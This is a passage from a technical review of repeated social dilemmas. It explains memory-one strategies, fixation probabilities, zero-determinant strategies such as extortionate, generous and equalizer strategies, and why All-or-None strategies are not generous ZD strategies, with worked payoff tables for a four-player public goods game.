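# Generous zero-determinant strategies and All-or-None strategies in repeated social dilemmas

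## Repeated group dilemmas, memory-one strategies and models of evolution

In a social dilemma, every member of a group prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, yet in any mixed group the defectors do better than the cooperators. Examples include managing a shared fishery and cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Players have little reason to cooperate if they meet only once, but when they meet repeatedly they can respond to what the others did before. Biologists call cooperation based on such responses direct reciprocity. Most of the theory concerns pairs, with the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma as the standard model. Reciprocity is harder in larger groups, partly because a player cannot retaliate against one defector without also harming everyone else.

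A strategy for a repeated game can depend on the whole history of play. Theorists usually assume that players remember only the last round, and ask which of these memory-one strategies evolution favours. The assumption is partly for convenience, but *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) also defends it with experimental evidence. People have trouble recalling their co-players' past decisions, and memory-one strategies describe most of what subjects do in the laboratory, although a co-player's average past behaviour also has some influence.

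Generous zero-determinant strategies and All-or-None strategies are both serious candidates for sustaining cooperation in groups. A generous zero-determinant strategy fixes a linear relation between a player's payoff and the co-players' average payoff, and accepts the larger share of any loss. All-or-None, which Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014) named in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, prescribes cooperation only after a round in which everyone cooperated or everyone defected. After a single defection in a cooperating group, a generous player will probably keep cooperating, while an All-or-None player defects in the next round. Comparing them requires a game, a notation for the strategies, a way to compute payoffs and a model of how strategies spread.

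### The dilemma and its payoffs

Each of n players chooses to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Write j for the number of a player's co-players who cooperate, so that j runs from 0 to n−1. A cooperator then earns a(j) and a defector earns b(j). Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, count a game as a social dilemma if its payoffs meet three conditions:

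- Players prefer their co-players to cooperate: a(j+1) ≥ a(j) and b(j+1) ≥ b(j).
- Within any mixed group, defectors earn more than cooperators: b(j+1) > a(j).
- Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection: a(n−1) > b(0).

The condition comparing defectors with cooperators concerns two players in the same round, not the two choices open to one player. A cooperator with j cooperating co-players is in a group with j+1 cooperators, so each defector in that group has j+1 cooperating co-players. A game can therefore meet the condition even if cooperating is sometimes the better choice. In the volunteer's dilemma, for example, one player has to pay a cost so that everyone receives a larger benefit. Anyone who volunteers earns less than those who don't, but a player earns more by volunteering if nobody else is going to.

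The public goods game is harsher. Each player decides whether to pay a cost c into a pool, the pool grows by a factor r (with 1 < r < n), and all n players share the result equally, contributors or not. Hence

a(j) = rc(j+1)/n − c and b(j) = rcj/n.

With four players, r = 2 and c = 1, the payoffs are:

| Cooperating co-players j | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator, a(j) | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
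| Defector, b(j) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

In every column, the defector earns 0.5 more than the contributor. A contribution of 1 is doubled and split equally among the four players, so the contributor gets back 0.5 and loses 0.5, whatever the others do. In general, the net cost of contributing is c(1 − r/n). Yet each player earns 1 if all four cooperate and nothing if all four defect. If one of four cooperators switches to defection, that player's payoff rises from 1 to 1.5 and the other three players' payoffs drop to 0.5. The net cost also depends on group size. With r = 2 and eight players, it rises to 0.75, because each player recovers a smaller share of their own contribution.

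With two players, the public goods game becomes the donation game, in which a cooperator bears a cost to give the co-player a benefit. Setting n = 2 gives a(1) = rc − c, a(0) = rc/2 − c, b(1) = rc/2 and b(0) = 0. A cooperator gives the co-player rc/2 and bears a net cost of c − rc/2, because half of the multiplied contribution comes back. If we write b for this benefit and c for this net cost, the payoffs are b − c for mutual cooperation, −c for cooperating with a defector, b for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 for mutual defection. The letter c therefore stands for the whole contribution in the public goods game and for the net cost in the donation game. With a contribution of 1 and r = 1.5, the benefit is 0.75 and the net cost is 0.25, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3.

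### Rules that depend on one round

A memory-one strategy assigns a probability of cooperating to each thing that a player can have experienced in the last round: the player's own action, C or D, together with the number j of cooperating co-players. Two actions times n values of j make 2n probabilities, and one can write the strategy as a vector

p = (p(C,n−1), …, p(C,0); p(D,n−1), …, p(D,0)).

ALLC (always cooperate) is a row of 2n ones, and ALLD (always defect) is a row of 2n zeros. In the two-player game, the four entries correspond to the last-round outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own action first. Tit-for-Tat, which copies the co-player's last move, is (1, 0; 1, 0). It is a reactive strategy. Such strategies do not depend on the player's own last action, so their two halves are identical.

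Generous Tit-for-Tat is the strategy (1, 1 − c/b; 1, 1 − c/b). A player who uses it always cooperates after the co-player cooperates, and cooperates with probability 1 − c/b after the co-player defects. If this probability were any higher, the co-player would gain by defecting. A co-player who defects once saves c now, but lowers the chance of receiving b in the next round from 1 to 1 − c/b. The expected loss is b × c/b = c, which exactly cancels the saving. If b = 3c, a generous Tit-for-Tat player forgives two defections in three.

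Tit-for-Tat extends to groups in several ways. Many earlier models used thresholds (cooperate if at least a given number of others did), but proportional Tit-for-Tat, with p(C,j) = p(D,j) = j/(n−1), has proved more natural for the theory that follows. In a group of four it is (1, 2/3, 1/3, 0; 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0), and for n = 2 it is Tit-for-Tat itself.

People also make mistakes, so most models include an execution error rate ε, the probability that a player does the opposite of what the strategy prescribes. An intended probability p becomes (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). With ε = 0.01, Tit-for-Tat becomes (0.99, 0.01; 0.99, 0.01).

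### From rules to payoffs

The payoff of a strategy in the repeated game is its average per round, usually over infinitely many rounds. If all players use memory-one strategies, the outcome of one round fixes the probabilities of every outcome in the next, and the game is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. Two Tit-for-Tat players with an error rate of 0.01 move between outcomes with these probabilities:

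| Last round | next CC | next CD | next DC | next DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.9801 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| CD | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 |
| DC | 0.0099 | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| DD | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |

After CC the players nearly always cooperate again. But one slip takes them to CD or DC, and from there they take turns defecting until another slip ends the pattern. The long-run share of rounds spent in each state is given by the stationary distribution, the shares that one more step of the chain leaves unchanged. Here each state's share is a quarter, because every column of the table sums to one, as every row does. Both players therefore earn (b − c)/2 on average, half of what they would earn from full cooperation, however rare the errors are, as long as they happen at all. At the same error rate, two generous Tit-for-Tat players with b = 3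 and c = 1 do far better, cooperating in about 98.5 per cent of their moves, because they forgive most slips in the following round.

Errors also make the long-run average independent of the opening moves, because the stationary distribution is unique when every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. Without errors, two Tit-for-Tat players could cooperate, defect or alternate forever, depending only on how they began.

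For a group of n players, the method is the same but the chain has 2^n states, one for each combination of who cooperated and who defected. The matrix of transition probabilities has 16 entries for two players, 1,024 for five and more than a million for ten. An evolutionary simulation has to repeat the calculation for every new mutant and every mixture of mutants and residents that can occur in a group. Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, simulated ten million mutants and put the practical limit between five and ten players. Pinheiro and colleagues simulated groups of ten, but with a smaller set of deterministic rules that depend only on the total number of cooperators in the last round. Simulations have therefore shown very little about memory-one play in groups of fifty or a hundred.

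### How strategies spread

Now take a population of N individuals, each with a strategy. The model forms groups of n at random, and averaging over the possible groups gives each strategy an expected payoff. A rule for updating then turns payoffs into changes in the number of users. The commonest in this literature is pairwise comparison, which Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco introduced in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*. One randomly chosen individual, with payoff π, compares itself with a randomly chosen role model, with payoff π′, and adopts the role model's strategy with probability

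1 / (1 + exp[−β(π′ − π)]).

The parameter β is the strength of selection. At β = 0, payoffs are irrelevant and the individual copies the role model with probability one half. If the role model earns one unit more, the probability is 0.73 at β = 1 and above 0.9999 at β = 10. For any finite β, people sometimes copy a worse strategy. As β grows without limit, they copy whoever earns more, however small the difference. Because β multiplies a payoff difference, the same β means stronger selection in a game with larger payoffs, which makes values of β hard to compare between papers. The process can describe imitation among people, or reproduction if payoff is interpreted as fitness.

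Imitation alone cannot introduce new strategies, so the model adds mutation. With a small probability μ, an individual adopts a random strategy instead of copying one. If no further mutation occurs, a single mutant in a population of residents will either die out or take over. The probability that it takes over is its fixation probability ρ.

Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, derive it step by step. Let φ(i) be the chance that i mutants eventually take over, so that φ(0) = 0 and φ(N) = 1. From i, the number of mutants can go down by one or up by one, and γ(i) is the ratio of the probability of a step down to that of a step up. Balancing the two kinds of step shows that each increment φ(i+1) − φ(i) equals γ(i) times the increment before it. All the increments together must add up to 1, which leaves

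ρ = φ(1) = 1 / (1 + Σ γ(1)γ(2)⋯γ(k)), with the sum running over k from 1 to N−1.

Under pairwise comparison, the ratio is γ(i) = exp[−β × (mutant payoff − resident payoff)], with both payoffs taken when there are i mutants. If mutants and residents earn the same, every γ(i) is 1, the sum is N−1, and ρ = 1/N. This is the neutral value because, without selection, each of the N individuals is equally likely to be the one whose strategy the whole population ends up with. A mutant is advantageous if its fixation probability is above 1/N and disadvantageous if it is below.

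In a population of 100 with β = 1, a neutral mutant takes over with a probability of 1 per cent. A mutant that always earns 0.1 more than the residents takes over with a probability of about 9.5 per cent, and one that always earns 0.1 less does so with a probability of about five in a million.

Payoff differences in repeated games are seldom constant, though, since a strategy's payoff depends on how common it is. Baek and colleagues put a single Tit-for-Tat player into a population of 100 defectors. They used the Moran process, in which individuals reproduce in proportion to their fitness, but the logic is the same. A lone Tit-for-Tat player earns almost the same as the defectors, but two or more do well against each other. The strategy's fixation probability is 0.013, slightly above the neutral 0.01.

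### Rare mutations and neutral drift

If mutations are rare enough, each mutant dies out or takes over before the next one appears, so the population nearly always consists of a single strategy. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006) proved, in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, that this limit reduces the long-run calculation for K strategies to a K × K matrix. The entry for moving from one strategy to another is the probability that the mutant arises times the probability that it takes over. The stationary distribution of the matrix gives the share of time the population spends at each strategy. For example, if strategies A and B arise equally often, and A takes over a population of B with probability 0.02 while B takes over a population of A with probability 0.005, the population spends 80 per cent of its time at A.

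Population size and the pattern of mutation still matter in the limit of rare mutation. In one three-strategy game that Fudenberg and Imhof analyse, a population of 10 spends 72 per cent of its time at one strategy, while a population of 50 spends 92 per cent at another. When they make users of the remaining strategy a hundred times less likely to mutate, that strategy's share in the population of 10 rises from 6 to 87 per cent.

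Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2012), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, found that for most games mutations are rare enough if μ is below 1/(N ln N), about 0.002 for a population of 100. The exception is a pair of strategies each of which does better when the other is common. Such a pair coexists for so long that the bound shrinks to exp(−N)/√N, about 4 × 10^−45 for N = 100, which is lower than any realistic mutation rate. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulates populations of 1,000 with μ = 0.01, about seventy times the 1/(N ln N) bound, and objects that many earlier pessimistic results about cooperation come from small populations with few mutations.

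Neutral drift is the spread of a strategy by chance when it earns the same as the resident strategy. Cooperative populations are especially vulnerable to it. Among Tit-for-Tat players who make no mistakes, everybody always cooperates, so an ALLC mutant behaves exactly like the rest. Selection does not act against it, and in a population of size N it takes over with probability 1/N. The population then cooperates as much as before, but nobody would retaliate against an ALLD mutant, so the next one can invade. Hilbe and colleagues see the same sequence in groups, where unconditional cooperators drift into a population of generous players and defectors follow. Errors change the odds of drift because strategies that behave identically under perfect play respond differently to a mistake. In a Tit-for-Tat population, errors favor ALLC, since an ALLC mutant avoids the long runs of alternating defection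 and therefore earns more than the residents.

### Nash equilibrium and evolutionary robustness

Papers on repeated games commonly use two notions of a "stable" strategy. A strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no player can earn more by switching away from it when everyone else uses it. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) uses "partner" for strategies that are never the first to defect and that sustain full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium. Evolutionary robustness applies to a resident strategy in a population of a given size, N. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) calls a resident robust if no mutant replaces it with a probability above 1/N.

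The two come apart because they depend on different payoffs. Write π(M,R) for what a mutant earns against a resident, and so on for the other pairs. The Nash condition is π(M,R) ≤ π(R,R), which concerns a lone deviator. Robustness concerns the whole path from one mutant to N of them, along which mutants increasingly meet each other. For two-player games under weak selection (β close to 0) and in large populations, the criterion in Stewart and Plotkin reduces to

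π(M,M) + 2π(M,R) ≤ π(R,M) + 2π(R,R).

The weights reflect the fact that, averaged over an invasion, a mutant meets its own kind about a third of the time.

ALLD illustrates the difference. It is a Nash equilibrium because nobody can do better against defectors than defect. If the mutant plays Tit-for-Tat and errors are very rare, the payoffs π(M,R), π(R,M) and π(R,R) are all practically zero, but two Tit-for-Tat players each earn (b − c)/2 against each other. The left side is therefore larger, so selection favours the replacement and ALLD is not robust, which agrees with the fixation probability of 0.013 above. The opposite can also happen. If a mutant earns more than the residents while rare but much less once common, the residents' strategy is not a Nash equilibrium, even though selection does not favour the mutant's takeover.

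For larger groups, *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2016) characterises the cooperative strategies that are robust, meaning that no mutant replaces them at more than the neutral rate. Robust strategies can still be replaced, since one neutral mutant in a hundred takes over in a population of 100. ALLC can replace a robust cooperative strategy in this way, and how often this happens depends on how many of the mutants that arise are neutral.

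## How zero-determinant strategies fix a linear relation between payoffs

In a repeated game every player's average payoff depends on what everyone does, so a single player might seem to have little say in how the payoffs compare. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved otherwise for two players. By choosing the four probabilities of a memory-one strategy suitably, a player X can force the long-run averages to satisfy

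α × π(X) + β × π(Y) + γ = 0

whatever the co-player Y does. X picks the numbers α, β and γ, within limits. Theorists had already done a great deal of work on memory-one strategies, and Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, recalls that the result took people by surprise.

Y cannot avoid the linear relation by remembering more rounds, because against a fixed memory-one strategy, any longer-memory strategy leads to the same average payoffs as some memory-one strategy.

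### The vanishing determinant

The original proof starts from the Markov chain for two memory-one players. Its stationary distribution v gives the long-run shares of the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD, with X's action first. Suppose that a quantity f takes a known value in each outcome. Its long-run average is then v·f, the sum of the four values weighted by their shares. Press and Dyson showed that, up to a scaling factor, v·f is the determinant of a 4 × 4 matrix. The last column of this matrix is f, and another column contains nothing but X's own probabilities:

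(p(CC) − 1, p(CD) − 1, p(DC), p(DD)).

A determinant with two identical columns is zero. X can choose probabilities that make its column equal to αS + βS′ + γ, where S and S′ list the payoffs of X and Y in the four outcomes. If f is the same combination, the determinant is zero and so is the long-run average of f, which fixes a linear relation between the players' average payoffs. Such a strategy is therefore called a zero-determinant (ZD) strategy. Y also controls a column and can fix a linear relation in the same way.

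Press and Dyson showed that X can fix Y's average payoff at any value between 1 and 3 under the conventional payoffs of 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Akin points out that Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund had already described such equalizer strategies in 1997. X cannot fix X's own payoff, because the only admissible solution to the equations for doing so is to repeat one's last action forever.

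X can also claim an unequal share. If X plays (11/13, 1/2; 7/26, 0), X's gain over the payoff of mutual defection is always three times Y's gain. Y's best reply is to cooperate in every round, which earns Y about 1.91 and X about 3.73, whereas mutual cooperation would give each of them 3. Press and Dyson called this extortion. In their numerical experiments, Y improved by small steps against an extortioner with a factor of 5, and X's payoff reached its maximum in every run, though they had no general proof that this must happen. However, two extortioners who meet earn only the payoff of mutual defection, which matters when extortioners compete in a population.

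With an extortion factor of 1 the two gains are equal, and one of the strategies that enforce this is Tit-for-Tat.

### Akin's lemma

The determinant does little to explain why zero-determinant strategies fix a linear relation between payoffs. Akin uses a much shorter argument and credits it to Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, though later writers call it Akin's lemma. The argument works for groups of any size, whatever strategies the co-players use.

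We can compare a player's strategy with the rule "repeat your last action", which cooperates with probability 1 after the player's own C and with probability 0 after the player's own D. Let q(t) be the probability that the player cooperates in round t. Averaging the repeat rule's entries over the possible outcomes of round t gives q(t). Averaging the entries of the player's actual strategy over the same outcomes gives q(t+1), because those entries are the probabilities of cooperating in the next round. The expected difference between the strategy and the repeat rule is therefore q(t+1) − q(t).

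Summing these differences over M rounds cancels all the intermediate terms and leaves q(M+1) − q(1), which lies between −1 and 1. The average difference per round is therefore at most 1/M in size, so it goes to zero as M grows.

The lemma holds because a player who has switched from cooperation to defection must switch back before switching to defection again, so the numbers of switches in the two directions never differ by more than one. For Tit-for-Tat, the differences from the repeat rule are (0, −1; 1, 0), so the lemma implies that CD and DC occur equally often in the long run. A Tit-for-Tat player therefore suffers from one-sided defection as often as the co-player does, and the two earn the same.

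Every memory-one strategy fixes a relation of this kind between the frequencies of outcomes. For instance, the share of rounds in which an All-or-None player cooperates while at least one co-player defects equals the share in which the whole group defects. In general, this relation cannot be rewritten as an equation between the player's payoff and the co-players' average payoff. ZD strategies are those whose differences from the repeat rule are a combination of payoffs.

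### The formula for groups

Suppose that a player in a group of n wants to enforce

π(others) = s × π(own) + (1 − s) × l,

where π(others) is the average payoff of the n−1 co-players. After any round, one can compare what the co-players earned with what this equation prescribes. Call the prescribed amount minus the actual amount their shortfall. Let the player's strategy be the repeat rule plus φ times the shortfall, for some positive number φ. The player is then more inclined to cooperate after rounds in which the co-players earned too little, and less inclined after rounds in which they earned too much. By Akin's lemma, φ times the average shortfall goes to zero, and the equation holds in the long run.

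It remains to write this out for each outcome. If the player cooperated together with j others, the player and those j cooperators each earned a(j), while the n−j−1 defectors earned b(j+1). If the player defected, the j cooperators earned a(j−1), and all the defectors, the player included, earned b(j). Substituting these payoffs gives the general formula, which Hilbe and colleagues state in their paper on alliances:

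p(C,j) = 1 + φ[(1 − s)(l − a(j)) − (n−j−1)/(n−1) × (b(j+1) − a(j))]

p(D,j) = φ[(1 − s)(l − b(j)) + j/(n−1) × (b(j) − a(j−1))]

In the public goods game, the payoff differences at the ends of these lines both equal c, the cost of contributing. The argument does not require the game to be a social dilemma, so the formula holds for any game in which payoffs depend only on a player's own action and the number of cooperators. The choice of game affects only which values of l, s and φ are possible.

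The baseline payoff l is what each player earns if everybody uses the strategy, because all the averages are then equal and the equation reduces to π = l as long as s is not 1. The slope s measures how much the co-players' average payoff changes with the player's own. At s = 0.8, theirs rises by 0.8 when the player's rises by 1. If s is negative, one side can gain only when the other loses.

The convergence factor φ determines how quickly the payoffs come to satisfy the enforced equation, but it does not appear in the equation itself. After M rounds, the two sides of the equation differ by at most 1/(φM), whatever the co-players have done. After 100 rounds, this bound is 0.01 for φ = 1 and 0.1 for φ = 0.1. A small φ brings the strategy close to the repeat rule, so the player responds weakly to each round and needs more rounds to correct an imbalance.

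All 2n entries must be probabilities, which restricts the parameters. After full cooperation the player cooperates with probability 1 − φ(1 − s)(a(n−1) − l), and after full defection with probability φ(1 − s)(l − b(0)). If s is below 1, the first probability would exceed 1 if the baseline l were above the full-cooperation payoff a(n−1), and the second would be negative if l were below the full-defection payoff b(0). In the public goods game, the baseline therefore lies between 0 and rc − c. The slope s lies between −1/(n−1) and 1.

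### Members of the family

Several familiar strategies turn out to be ZD strategies of the public goods game. The table writes s* for the slope ((n−1)r − n)/((n−1)r).

| Strategy | Baseline l | Slope s |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0 | s* |
| Extortionate | 0 | between 0 and 1 |
| pTFT | drops out of the equation | 1 |
| Equalizer | any feasible value | 0 |
| Generous | rc − c | between 0 and 1 |
| ALLC | rc − c | s* |

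Setting s = 1 and φ = 1/c gives proportional Tit-for-Tat (pTFT), which earns a player exactly the average of the others' payoffs. An extortionate player's baseline is the payoff of full defection, while a generous player's is the payoff of full cooperation. The extortionate player never cooperates after a round in which everyone defected, and the generous player always cooperates after a round in which everyone cooperated. An equalizer holds the co-players' average payoff at l. In the donation game, Generous Tit-for-Tat is an equalizer that fixes the co-player's payoff at b − c.

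For an extortioner in the group of four with r = 2 and c = 1, setting s = 0.8 and φ = 1 in the formula gives the strategy (0.80, 0.57, 0.33, 0.10; 0.70, 0.47, 0.23, 0). Its long-run results against various co-players are as follows.

| The three co-players | Extortioner's payoff | Co-players' average |
|---|---|---|
| All always cooperate | 1.11 | 0.89 |
| Two always cooperate, one always defects | 0.74 | 0.59 |
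| Each cooperates at random half the time | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| All always defect | 0 | 0 |

The co-players' average is always 80 per cent of the extortioner's payoff. As a group, the co-players do best by cooperating in every round, which is also best for the extortioner. But the enforced equation constrains only their average. In the second row, a co-player who switches from full cooperation to permanent defection raises its payoff from 0.89 to 1.26, while the two who still cooperate earn 0.26 each. In a two-player game, the victim of extortion can do no better than cooperate, but in a group the victims still face a social dilemma among themselves, and one of them can even earn more than the extortioner. Similarly, pTFT matches the group's average without making the other members' payoffs equal.

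Because the formula has three free parameters, it is hard to tell by looking at a strategy whether suitable values exist. In their evolutionary study, Hilbe and colleagues give a simple test for the public goods game. A memory-one strategy is ZD if and only if

- p(C,j) and p(D,j) each change by equal steps as j increases, and
- the difference p(C,j) − p(D,j) is the same for every j.

The extortioner above passes, with steps of about 0.23 and a constant difference of 0.10. One starting value, the size of the step and the difference between the two halves fully determine a strategy that passes, and these three numbers correspond to l, s and φ. The ZD strategies therefore form a three-dimensional set within a space of 2n dimensions, which is four dimensions for two players and twenty for ten.

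With n = 2 there are no successive steps to compare, so only the condition on the difference matters, and every reactive strategy meets it. With n = 3, a reactive strategy's probability for one cooperating co-player must also be halfway between the other two. The threshold versions of Tit-for-Tat do not meet this condition, since they jump from 0 to 1 at one value of j. All-or-None violates at least one of the conditions in groups of every size. In a pair, its difference p(C,j) − p(D,j) is 1 after the co-player cooperated and −1 after the co-player defected. In larger groups, its p(C,j) stays at 0 until j reaches n−1 and then jumps to 1. Therefore, no All-or-None strategy is a generous ZD strategy.

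The linear equations also make payoffs much easier to calculate. If all n players use ZD strategies, each imposes one equation, and n equations are usually enough to determine n payoffs without the 2^n states of the Markov chain. Ueda and Tanaka (2020), in *Linear algebraic structure of zero-determinant strategies in repeated games*, proved that such equations can never contradict one another. For the public goods game, Hilbe and colleagues solve them explicitly. Give each player the weight

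κ = (n−1)(1−s) / (1 + (n−1)s),

and let L be the average of the players' baselines with these weights. A player with weight κ and baseline l then earns L + κ(L − l). For the extortioner among three unconditional cooperators, κ is 0.18 for the extortioner and 1 for each cooperator, so L = 0.94, and the payoffs come out at 1.11 and 0.89 as in the table.

The method fails when everyone plays pTFT. Every player then imposes the same condition, that payoffs be equal, so all the weights are zero and the strategies alone don't determine how high the payoffs are. With rare errors, each player gets half the payoff of full cooperation, as two Tit-for-Tat players do.

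### What larger groups take away

A single player can enforce fewer relations as the group grows. An extortioner has l = 0, which makes p(D,0) = 0, so p(D,j) is just j times the size of the step. The step cannot be negative, or the other entries would be too. In terms of the slope, this means that s is at least s*, and the extortion factor 1/s is at most

(n−1)r / ((n−1)r − n),

provided that (n−1)r is greater than n. If it is not, the factor has no upper limit. Two players in a public goods game are always in that fortunate position, because r is then below 2.

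When the extortioner reaches the limit, the step is zero and the player ignores what the others do. After defecting once, the player defects forever, so the strategy amounts to ALLD in the long run. No conditional strategy can impose a worse ratio on the co-players than plain defection does, because the extortioner's harshest sanction is to give nothing. When a co-player contributes c, the co-players together get back (n−1)rc/n. If this is more than c, they profit as a group from contributing even when the extortioner gives nothing.

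In pairs, the slope of ALLD is negative because a defector gains only what the other player loses. In groups with (n−1)r > n, the slope is positive, so ALLD meets the definition of an extortionate strategy and, by the same reasoning, ALLC meets the definition of a generous one.

Equalizers disappear altogether. To hold the co-players' average at l, a player must be able to keep it down to l when they all cooperate, and the most the player can do is defect, which leaves each of them with (n−1)rc/n − c. The player must also be able to lift the average to l when they all defect, and the most that cooperation can give each of them is rc/n. An equalizer exists only if the former amount is no larger than the latter, which works out to n ≤ 2r/(r−1). With r = 2 and c = 1, the limits are:

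| Group size n | Largest extortion factor | Values at which one player can fix the co-players' average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.5 only |
| 5 | 2.67 | none |
| 8 | 2.33 | none |
| 20 | 2.11 | none |

In very large groups, the extortion factor approaches r/(r−1), which is 2 here. In the group of four, a player can fix the average at 0.5 by reversing pTFT and cooperating with probability 1 − j/3, which makes the player more likely to cooperate when fewer of the others do.

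Pan, Hao and colleagues (2015), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game*, reached the same limits independently. They extended Press and Dyson's argument to a determinant with 2^n rows and showed that one of its columns still depends on a single player's strategy. Their figures look different partly because they compare the extortioner's surplus with the sum of the co-players' surpluses, so their ratio must be multiplied by n−1 to give the factor used here. They also count the contribution that a defector keeps as part of the payoff, which adds c to everyone's total. After these conversions the two accounts agree, including on how the equalizers' range gradually narrows to a single value as r rises. Since Hilbe and colleagues rely on Akin's lemma instead, the agreement is a useful check on both.

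Pan and colleagues conclude from the formula that a higher multiplication factor r protects people from extortion. In a group of eight, raising r from 2 to 4 lowers the largest extortion factor from 2.33 to 1.4. The co-players then profit more from their own contributions, so one person's refusal to contribute matters less.

Players can regain some control by acting together. If k players adopt the same ZD strategy with slope s, adding up their equations shows that they enforce a linear relation between their average payoff and the outsiders'. The baseline stays the same, and the slope becomes (s(n−1) − (k−1))/(n−k). Extortion has no upper limit once the alliance makes up at least a share (r−1)/r of the group, which is half when r = 2. In the group of four, two permanent defectors hold the other two players to an average payoff of zero, because each contribution of 1 returns only 0.5 to each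 outsider, or 1 in total.

Hilbe and colleagues also simulated alliances in groups of seven with r = 3, where the outsiders played random memory-one strategies. Extortionate alliances did best relative to the outsiders. Generous alliances, once they were large enough, earned the highest absolute payoffs, because extortionate and pTFT allies also hurt one another when they retaliate against outsiders.

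These limits depend on the game. In the volunteer's dilemma, where one player must volunteer at a cost c for everyone to receive b, a lone extortioner needs a slope of at least 1 − c/(b(n−1)). With b = 1.5 and c = 1, the extortion factor is at most 1.29 in a group of four and 1.04 in a group of twenty. Even an alliance of all players but one cannot exceed a factor of b/(b−c), which is 3 here. The only relation a single player can enforce in every social dilemma and at every group size is pTFT's, in which the player's payoff equals the co-players' average.

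### Finite games, unsettled averages and discounting

The theorem is usually stated in terms of average payoffs over an infinite game. These averages do not always converge, although the usual statement assumes they do. Suppose a Tit-for-Tat player faces a co-player who alternates between blocks of cooperation and defection, each three times as long as the last. The co-player's overall rate of cooperation swings between about a quarter and three quarters forever, so neither player's average payoff converges.

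Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, uses this example to show that ZD players control more than a linear relation between average payoffs. A shortfall averages out at zero as long as its running total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the total could still reach 1,000 after a million rounds. Ueda proves that under a ZD strategy the expected running total stays within a fixed bound, whether or not any average exists. In the block example, the two players' total payoffs never differ by more than one round of one-sided defection can produce.

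For payoffs, Ueda's bound is the error bound 1/(φM) multiplied by the number of rounds, and the earlier proof for finite games already implied it. The new result is more general because it allows more than two actions and covers any quantity that a player can tie to changes in their own behaviour, not only payoffs. It also gives a reason to prefer the larger φ when two ZD strategies enforce the same equation, because a larger φ keeps the running total within tighter bounds.

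With discounting, players value each round at δ times the one before, with δ below 1. The weighted averages then always exist, but the opening move now affects them. Replacing each entry p(S,j), where S is the player's own last action, with δp(S,j) + (1−δ)p₀, where p₀ is the probability of cooperating in the first round, preserves the cancellation in Akin's lemma. For an extortioner, this expression must be 0 after full defection, so the extortioner must open with defection. For a generous player, it must be 1 after full cooperation, so the generous player must open with cooperation.

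No opening move can meet both requirements for exact equality with the others' payoffs at once. A Tit-for-Tat player who opens with cooperation against a player who always defects loses the first round and never makes up the loss. In the donation game, their discounted average payoffs then differ by (1−δ)(b + c), which is 0.04 when b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.99.

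## Generous zero-determinant strategies and when they resist invasion

Stewart and Plotkin call a two-player ZD strategy generous if its baseline is the payoff of mutual cooperation, b − c, and its slope s is positive. (They write χ for the slope, so their χ is the inverse of Press and Dyson's extortion factor.) The effect is easiest to see in terms of losses. Let a player's loss be the amount by which their average payoff falls short of b − c. The enforced equation then becomes

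co-player's loss = s × own loss.

At a slope of s = 0.8, a co-player's defections that lower the generous player's payoff by 1 per round lower the co-player's payoff by 0.8. A generous player with a slope below 1 earns less than the co-player unless both earn b − c, so it can never win a match.

Stewart and Plotkin ran a tournament modelled on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's 1980 contests, in which strategies play one another in pairs. Their generous ZD strategy scored highly but won few matches, while their extortionate one won many and scored poorly. Freeman Dyson concluded from this, in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), that the strategy with the best outcome is the worst for evolution. That would follow if winning matches determined evolutionary success, but in the population models of this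 literature, people imitate whoever has the higher average payoff, and a player who loses every match narrowly can still have the highest average.

### Generosity in groups

In a public goods game, losses are measured from rc − c, and the co-players' average loss is s times the generous player's own.

The name "generous" fits only games in which full cooperation is the best outcome for the group. In the volunteer's dilemma, each volunteer beyond the first lowers their own payoff without helping anyone, so a group can do better than full cooperation. When it does, the "generous" player earns more than the others under the same equation.

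With the convergence factor φ = 1/c, Hilbe and colleagues obtain simple formulas for the public goods game:

p(C,j) = j/(n−1) + (1−s)(n−j−1)r/n

p(D,j) = j/(n−1) + (1−s)((n−j)r − n)/n

The term j/(n−1) is proportional Tit-for-Tat, and the rest is the adjustment for generosity. After cooperating, a generous player adds (1−s)r/n to the pTFT probability for every co-player who defected. With n = 4, r = 2 and s = 0.8, the probabilities are:

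| Cooperating co-players j | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous, after own cooperation | 1 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Generous, after own defection | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| pTFT, after either | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

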